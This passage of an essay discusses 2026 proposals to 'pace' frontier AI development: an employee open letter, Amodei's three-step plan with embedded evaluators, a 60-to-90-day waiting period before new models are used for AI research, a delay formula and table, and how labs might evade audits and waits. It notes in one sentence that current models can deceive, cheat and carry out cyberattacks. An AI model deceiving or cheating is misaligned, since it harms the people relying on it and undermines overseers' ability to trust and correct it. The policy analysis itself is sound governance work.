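Many of the people who build these systems want governments to prepare in this way. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter did not demand an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

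thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who worked on Forethought's estimates of *r*. Pausing means stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On this view, most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, because the opponents' idea of fast progress does not include the rocket. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether automated research will produce such an acceleration at all.

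In September, Amodei called for companies to start slowing down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

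Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the proposal but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right, the public would see slower progress while research inside the laboratories continued at full speed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Delaying a model gives a company time to fix a known fault but does not slow its competitors.

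Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's objection applies the companies' dilemma to countries. Amodei's answer is to hold China back at the same time by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would itself slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Neither answer addresses Xi's objection, and the chip restrictions probably strengthen it.

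The American government has accepted some related measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that a White House accord with AI companies supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the speed of research.

### A speed limit on the loop

Ord suggests limiting how much capability may rise in a month and requiring laboratories to report their generation times. A monthly limit would need a measure that companies could not easily manipulate. If regulators used an index of general capability, a company could stay within the limit while training a model that was mediocre at most tasks but excellent at AI research, the skill that drives recursive self-improvement.

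On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a limit on time instead, as part of an outline for a law that would also require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait considerably. This would set a minimum generation time for any loop that depends on new frontier models, so by Ord's theorem that loop could not produce singular growth. The wording leaves open whether a company could avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none significant by itself.

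Waiting 60 days to use a new model delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, waiting *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
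| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delays from successive AI models add up, but they may fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These figures depend on the assumptions of a single forecasting model. The table suggests that a waiting period works best when each new AI model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it.

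Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, which it may lengthen. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The number does not measure how serious the problems were, but it is some evidence that a laboratory can make good use of a delay of weeks.

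Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says laboratories still give less access than they promised because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. A company could evade a waiting period too, since outsiders can enforce the wait only if they can see which models it uses for research.

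Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Punto Informatico, a law may have better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. If a bill introduced in January 2027 took as long as the EU's AI Act, it would become law in the spring of 2030. Todd's extrapolation suggests that Claude could be close to automating all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.
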